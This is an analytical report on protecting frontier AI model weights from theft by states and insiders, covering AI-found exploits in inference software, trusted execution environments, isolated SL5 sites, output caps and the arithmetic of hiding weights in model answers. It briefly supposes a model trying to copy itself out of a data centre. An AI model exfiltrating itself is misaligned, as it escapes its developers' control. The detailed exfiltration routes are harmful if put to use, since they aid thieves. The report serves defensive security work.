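AI models have made it much easier to turn a software flaw into a working attack. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and found the model around seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better.

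Mythos Preview is particularly good at combining flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to build complete attack chains from separate weaknesses. The vLLM and Triton attacks were both chains of this kind, and each began with an error message that revealed information it should not have. In controlled tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the model find and exploit flaws without help, doing work that would take human professionals days.

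Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, one of the most thoroughly audited programs, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

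Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to find flaws in the inference code. A state may have models comparable to the defender's, or may steal or rent access to someone else's. Keeping the code secret offers limited protection, since Mythos Preview can also develop exploits for closed-source software, according to Anthropic. The defender has the advantage of being able to search its code and fix the flaws it finds before release.

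The advantage is greater for small programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full inference system contains 40 exploitable flaws and the developer has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The developer then has only about a 13 per cent chance of finding them all, compared with about 90 per cent for a program with two flaws. A state needs only one missed flaw, so better bug-finding alone does not make a large system safe.

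Once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, and a model that writes exploits quickly shortens the time a developer has to update. According to NVD's record, Red Hat, which includes vLLM in its products, was still adding security advisories for the image flaw in late June 2026, almost five months after the flaw was disclosed. Epoch AI concludes that wide access to such exploit-writing capabilities would require much faster patching. An AI developer can update its own servers sooner than a company with many customers, but it must approve each new measurement and withdraw the old one.

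### Could a small, verified program close the route?

RAND's condition that the TEE run only audited code suggests addressing these problems by making the program small enough to check completely. Formal verification goes further than an audit by proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification says. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. It took them roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. AI models can now write computer-checked proofs, which should greatly reduce the work.

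Inference software is much larger than seL4 and changes quickly. Judging by the flaw listings on vuln.today, vLLM went from version 0.14.1, which fixed the image flaw disclosed in February 2026, to version 0.32.0 by late October. That is about one new version every two weeks. Developers change serving code to support new models and get more answers from each GPU, so freezing it for a six-month review would cost them money.

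Audits find serious problems. The security company X41 discovered that an altered header could bypass vLLM's login check, according to *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)*, a notice from Uganda's computer emergency response team (CERT.UG). But the flaw had existed since version 0.3.0, from early 2024, and X41 didn't publish it until June 2026. An audit also covers only the version that the auditors read.

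Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more optimistic, expecting that a well-designed program could load many different models and might not need frequent changes. That is plausible for the part that handles keys and decrypts the weights, but less so for the part that performs the calculations.

A developer could use a separate server, which holds no weights, to decode users' images and convert their text to tokens. A small verified program would accept only lists of token numbers, check that each number is within the permitted range, and pass them to the inference engine. The vLLM image attack would then take over a server that holds no weights. The range check would guard against flaws like one vuln.today describes in vLLM, in which an invalid token number could crash the engine or overwrite data in the GPU's memory.

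The verified program should also hold the key, in a separate TEE, and give the engine only decrypted weights. An intruder who took over the engine could then no longer leak just the 32-byte key. He would have to extract the weights themselves, and the verified program could control how much data the engine sends out.

The proof would still depend on assumptions about the machine, normally including that the processor behaves as documented. Heckler, however, changed a program's data through an interrupt that the program's developers did not expect. The proof would therefore have to cover a hostile host as well as hostile users. It would not cover the GPU's firmware, and the large, changing inference engine would remain exposed to any flaw that well-formed requests can trigger.

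Exploiting the inference code is therefore more promising for a state than altering a chip, and less risky than sending someone into the data centre. It would be considerably harder if a verified program held the key, but most of the difficulty would then lie in getting the weights out.

### Tests of the software route

To test whether its inference code can be exploited, a developer could run its real inference service on dummy weights with confidential computing enabled. It would give an outside team an ordinary customer account, the strongest available AI models and several months. The team would try to run code inside the TEE, then extract either the key or a large part of the weights. A second team would start with control of the host. If either team succeeded, that would show that weights can be stolen this way from that system. If both failed, the time and resources they used would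 give a rough minimum for what the theft requires.

Repeating the exercise for each major release would show whether searching for flaws can keep up with development. If AI tools found fewer exploitable flaws each time, even as the code changed, that would suggest it can. If they found a similar number in every release, the developer would have to rely on separating the key and parser from the engine.

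Composition attacks need their own test. A developer could publish the operations its accelerators permit, put a grid of random numbers where the weights would be, and pay anyone who reconstructs the grid. It could also try Ascend-CC's checks on a large model spread over many accelerators and serving thousands of users at once. The useful measurements would be how much the checks slow the model and how many legitimate sequences of operations the accelerator rejects, because engineers are likely to loosen a check that keeps interrupting the service.

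## What confidential computing adds once other defences are in place

A thief who breaks the TEE still has to get the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy, out of the building. Plans for resisting a state therefore call for isolated networks, shielded rooms and vetted staff around the servers, and for limits on how much data can leave. How much confidential computing adds to such a site depends on how well these defences would work without it and which thieves they would fail to stop.

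### The site in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts the most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. The developer trains models there and uses them for its own work, but customers cannot send requests. Within the network, only machines in zones called Weight Enclaves have direct access to the weights. Despite the name, a Weight Enclave is a group of machines in one building, and the TEE is a feature of the chips inside them. The machines run only software that the developer has tested and signed, so engineers cannot type in new code and run it there. Anything too large for the zone's restricted outgoing connection, such as a copy of the weights for another site, must travel on encrypted disks.

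The rooms follow the US government's rules for places that hold its most secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and only people with permission can enter, through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding blocks radio signals, and filters on the power supply stop eavesdroppers from inferring the machines' activity from the current they draw. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

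The draft sorts employees into five levels according to what they can reach. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The company interviews them and their references, and screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company's vetting has inherent limits and that developers may need the government's help. They also leave open whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow enough monitoring of staff.

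### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites built solely to run trained models. Each site would have strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Requests could enter through one diode and answers leave through another, so an intruder could not use the incoming link to send anything out. Engineers would prove mathematically that the protocols between the parts work as specified.

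*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young, explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. Comer and Young (2026) list the steps an AI data centre performs, remove every unnecessary step and feature, and set rules for what remains. The site they describe tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software on custom equipment without networking, and has very few people inside. They conclude that adding controls to general-purpose equipment "has limited upside".

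That conclusion counts against today's confidential computing, which adds protection to general-purpose servers. In its summary of the August design, RAND credits partitioning, diodes and formal methods with protecting the weights and does not mention TEEs. The two approaches are compatible, though, because the sealed device that RAND proposed in 2024, which could run a model but never output its weights, would be a special-purpose TEE.

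RAND says developers can build these sites now with proven technology. The sites require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people and updates it every few weeks could not run its whole business this way.

### Limiting how much data can leave

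At SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 GB to leave an isolated network each month, counting disks and paper as well as network traffic. At that rate, a thief would need 20 months to take a 1 TB model. But he needs only four bits of each weight, and he may be able to leave out part of the model. Many large models consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. A tenth of a 1 TB model is 100 GB, which would take two months to remove.

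For SL4, RAND suggests that a site's outgoing connections carry no more than 5 per cent of the model's size per year. At that rate, the full model would take 20 years to leak. An SL5 site must also meet the SL4 requirements, so a site with a 1 TB model could send only 50 GB a year over its connections. Any other data allowed under the monthly limit would have to leave on disks or paper, which several people must review and approve. The monthly limit is stricter than the yearly one only for models larger than 12 TB.

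A cap on outgoing data works regardless of how the thief reached the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. A forged attestation report, a backdoored chip or a flaw in the inference code may expose readable weights, but none of them raises the cap. RAND suggests enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables, and Thiergart and colleagues rely on it to hold even when nobody notices the theft. They also treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, which the same cap would slow down.

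The cap on outbound data has to cover every route out, including the separate network that administrators use to manage the servers. The encrypted weights must also stay behind the cap, because a thief who already has a copy needs to extract only the 32-byte key. A cap does not protect training methods either, because the most valuable ones may amount to a few lines of code, as Thiergart says in the talk *Security*.

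Developers can also restrict what permitted traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, recommends that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request. An implant could then no longer send data unprompted, but a thief with customer accounts could still send requests and receive pieces of the model hidden in the replies.

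### Small models and heavy output

A cap on outbound data is useful only if the model is much larger than the data that must leave for legitimate reasons. An attacker could extract a 20 GB model in 12 days without exceeding RAND's SL5 allowance. RAND accepts that the approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

Large outputs cause the same problem. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an attacker who has taken over an inference server, can read the weights and hides them in answers to accounts he controls. The number of days he needs is

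T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts he controls and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to a tenth. The upper values give these times:

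| What each user receives per day | Time to steal the full weights | Time if compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and an image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the thief each day. With text alone, the thief would then have about a 0.25 per cent chance of getting the full weights out undetected, but an 83 per cent chance with the compressed version.

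However, the compressed version may be much worse than the original. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model with 1.5 billion weights to just over one bit per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the table's 1/32, it fell to 48.4 per cent. A model with seven billion weights fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at more than two bits per weight, though it was retrained much less. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress, but they did not measure how well a large model performs after compression. RAND's assumption of compression to a tenth, about 1.6 bits per weight, is within the range they tested.

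The cap would be hard to apply to a mass-market service. If each user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 KB, RAND's monthly allowance would serve about 55,000 users. A hundred million users would receive 3 TB a day, three times the size of the 1 TB model. Spreading users over many sites reduces the traffic from each one, but every site needs its own copy of the weights.

Developers can reduce the traffic instead. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a developer who compresses the answers can set a lower cap on traffic. It also suggests that a weaker model write the full text for the user, asking the most capable model only questions with very short answers. Thiergart and colleagues propose removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the protected zone, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models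 carry it out.

A cap forces the thief to work slowly, so the developer can also change the weights during the theft. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that periodically transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. They could undo much of the transformation mathematically for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder. The defence might delay the thief, though a state could probably improve on their attack.

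RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate users. Much of the disagreement may come from picturing different services, since a strict cap that works for a research site with a few hundred users would be unworkable for a video service with millions.

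### What makes a layer independent

RAND defines an independent security layer as one that should stay secure even if every other layer has failed completely. Testers have to attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as having failed. RAND requires two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a more capable attacker is more likely to know of undisclosed flaws and use methods that defenders have not foreseen.

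Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has three layers and a state has a 0.2 chance of beating each. If the layers are independent, its chance of beating all three is 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that the state knows of one flaw that defeats all three at once. Its chance of success becomes

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.1072

or about 10.7 per cent. Adding five more layers with the same shared flaw barely helps, because the total cannot fall below 10 per cent. If the developer instead replaces one of the three layers with one that the flaw does not affect, the state's chance falls to (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.0272, or about 2.7 per cent. For this developer, one layer that fails for different reasons is worth more than five that fail together.

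Many of the defences around a TEE rely on the same chips or vendors:

| Defence | What it relies on | If the chip vendor's keys or hardware fail |
|---|---|---|
| Key release after attestation | The vendor's attestation keys | Fails |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | The GPU maker's hardware and firmware | Fails if the fault is the GPU maker's |
| Checks that accelerators run only signed code | The accelerator's firmware | Fails if the fault is the accelerator maker's |
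| Output cap | A limited cable or a simple programmable chip | Holds if another company made the chip |
| Isolated network | The absence of outside connections | Holds |
| Guards and staff vetting | People | Holds, unless an insider caused the failure |

A developer could therefore count the TEE, the encrypted GPU links and the signed-code checks as three layers, when a single stolen key or a backdoor in the GPU might defeat all of them. The output cap can have a similar weakness, because a developer could easily buy the TEE and the device meant to limit the damage if the TEE fails from the same company. For SL4, RAND calls for every outside connection to pass through simple special-purpose hardware, such as an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. AMD has owned Xilinx, the largest FPGA maker, since 2022, and Intel sold a majority stake in Altera, the second largest,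 only in 2025.

The SL5 draft addresses this danger on the links between sites. Following a US National Security Agency rule, it requires at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. It has no such requirement for accelerators, which developers can buy from only a few suppliers.

Running the same work on several vendors' chips and comparing the results would not prevent theft of the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses repeated computation and cross-checks so that two parties who distrust each other need not both trust any digital component. That method can expose a machine that gives a false result, but a machine that gives the right answer may still be leaking the weights. Each extra machine that holds the weights also gives a thief another target.

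One person can also undermine several defences. A site manager working for a foreign intelligence service could admit an accomplice, alter the logs and approve a change to the output cap. The draft's two-person rule helps, but a developer should also give control of the cap to staff who do not run the servers.

### Whether an isolated site still needs a TEE

Some of these designs suggest that confidential computing is redundant inside an isolated site. For SL5, RAND proposes storing weights either on a completely isolated network or in the sealed device. Without a TEE, an intruder who takes over a server on the isolated network can read its memory, but has no connection for sending the weights out. A TEE also adds complex firmware that outsiders cannot fully inspect, which conflicts with Comer and Young's advice to remove every unnecessary feature.

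The benefit of a TEE shrinks as the other defences improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 60 per cent chance of beating all the other defences at a poorly defended site, and that a TEE would then stop it half the time. Adding the TEE prevents theft in 30 cases out of 100. At a site where the other defences fail only 10 per cent of the time, the same TEE prevents theft in five cases out of 100. It still halves the risk, and a developer whose model is valuable enough to justify a state's top-priority operation may find that well worth having.

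The opposite view is that inside an isolated site the TEE is the only barrier against insiders, because the guards already let them in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both states and sophisticated insiders as threats to these sites, and a state can recruit an insider. Secure rooms have failed to stop insiders before. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents onto discs in a secure facility in Iraq and carried them out.

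A cap on outbound network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out. A 1 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail, and at 100 megabytes a second it fills in under three hours. An administrator would have to connect the card without his colleagues noticing and get it past a search. If he managed this, he would leave with a working model unless the server used a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE may make the copy useless, because he would have only ciphertext and still need the key. The cap still helps if a thief breaks the TEE remotely, because it limits how much he can send out.

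The TEE is one of several barriers. The SL5 draft also requires two people in the room, and RAND would physically remove or disable the machines' USB ports and inspect the machines about once a week. The TEE is weaker against insiders than against remote hackers, because a technician can attach an interposer.

Some insiders have legitimate access to readable weights. At SL3, RAND would let up to 50 people run any code they like on the weights inside an isolated network, because some research requires it. A TEE cannot hide the weights from these researchers without preventing that research. At an isolated site, confidential computing is most useful on inference servers, where no employee needs to see the weights. Research machines have to rely more on searches, supervision and a short list of authorised users.

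### Whether any site can stop a leading state

If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, and no system can seriously hinder a leading state, both the TEE and the defences around it would only delay the theft. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, and expected developers to need help from the national security community to achieve it. In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart said AI developers were not on track to have the option of SL5 and asked whether they could continue inference at that level at all. She thought the effort would at least make attacks much more expensive.

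By August 2026 RAND was saying that developers could build an SL5 inference site with existing technology. This was a modest change, because RAND made the site feasible by giving up flexible software and open connections. Detailed design and prototyping are still to come, so nobody knows how well such a site would withstand a skilled attacker. Official guidance is also at an early stage, since *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is an initial draft that offers basic recommendations.

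The public record gives the pessimists some support. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged its centrifuges, which shows that a state can get malicious code across an air gap. It is weaker evidence that a state could extract a terabyte of model weights, since Stuxnet could do its damage without sending any data out. That makes it a closer precedent for sabotage than for theft.

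A working cap on outgoing data can hinder even a top state trying to steal a very large model, so the claim that no system could do so is too strong. The state would have to leave the cap in place and wait, disable it unnoticed, or send someone in to carry the weights out. Each option takes time or exposes people to arrest. The claim is more plausible for a small model, a public service with heavy output, or a site whose managers the state has recruited.

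### Cost and the next generation of chips

Confidential computing is a small burden compared with the other requirements of an SL5 site. If it reduces throughput by 1 to 3 per cent, as Asad and Grunseid measured on a well-configured server, a site with 100,000 GPUs loses the capacity of 1,000 to 3,000 of them. An isolated site cannot serve outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to accept this when models can automate AI research, because a model may then be worth more for the developer's own research than for sale. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow work and collaboration.

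Isolation could also restrict training. Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. A developer training one model across several sites might have to carry updates between them on disks, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules.

Accelerators with better security may arrive too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. If a new security feature took three years from request to delivery, a developer that asked for it in early 2027 would receive it in 2030. The task force also wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, which leaves no time to order new chips. Developers can hire guards and replace cables much sooner, which is a reason to build the other layers first and order the chips now.

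Rack-scale products fill one of the gaps. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts its links, so a large model can run across a whole rack without sending readable weights over any connection that a technician could tap. This meets the SL5 draft's requirement for encrypted links between accelerators, but link encryption does not meet the draft's other requirements, such as accelerators that detect tampering or prevent composition attacks. VentureBeat reports that AMD's competing Helios rack emphasizes open standards more than building confidential computing into every component.

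Vera Rubin also changes whom the developer has to trust. Its processors are NVIDIA's own, so a thief with a stolen Intel or AMD attestation key could not use it to impersonate one of these racks. This leaves attackers with two fewer companies to target, but makes NVIDIA responsible for the processors, the GPUs, the links between them and the certificates that authenticate them all. A developer that buys these racks therefore has more reason to get its output cap, network encryption and monitoring equipment from other companies.
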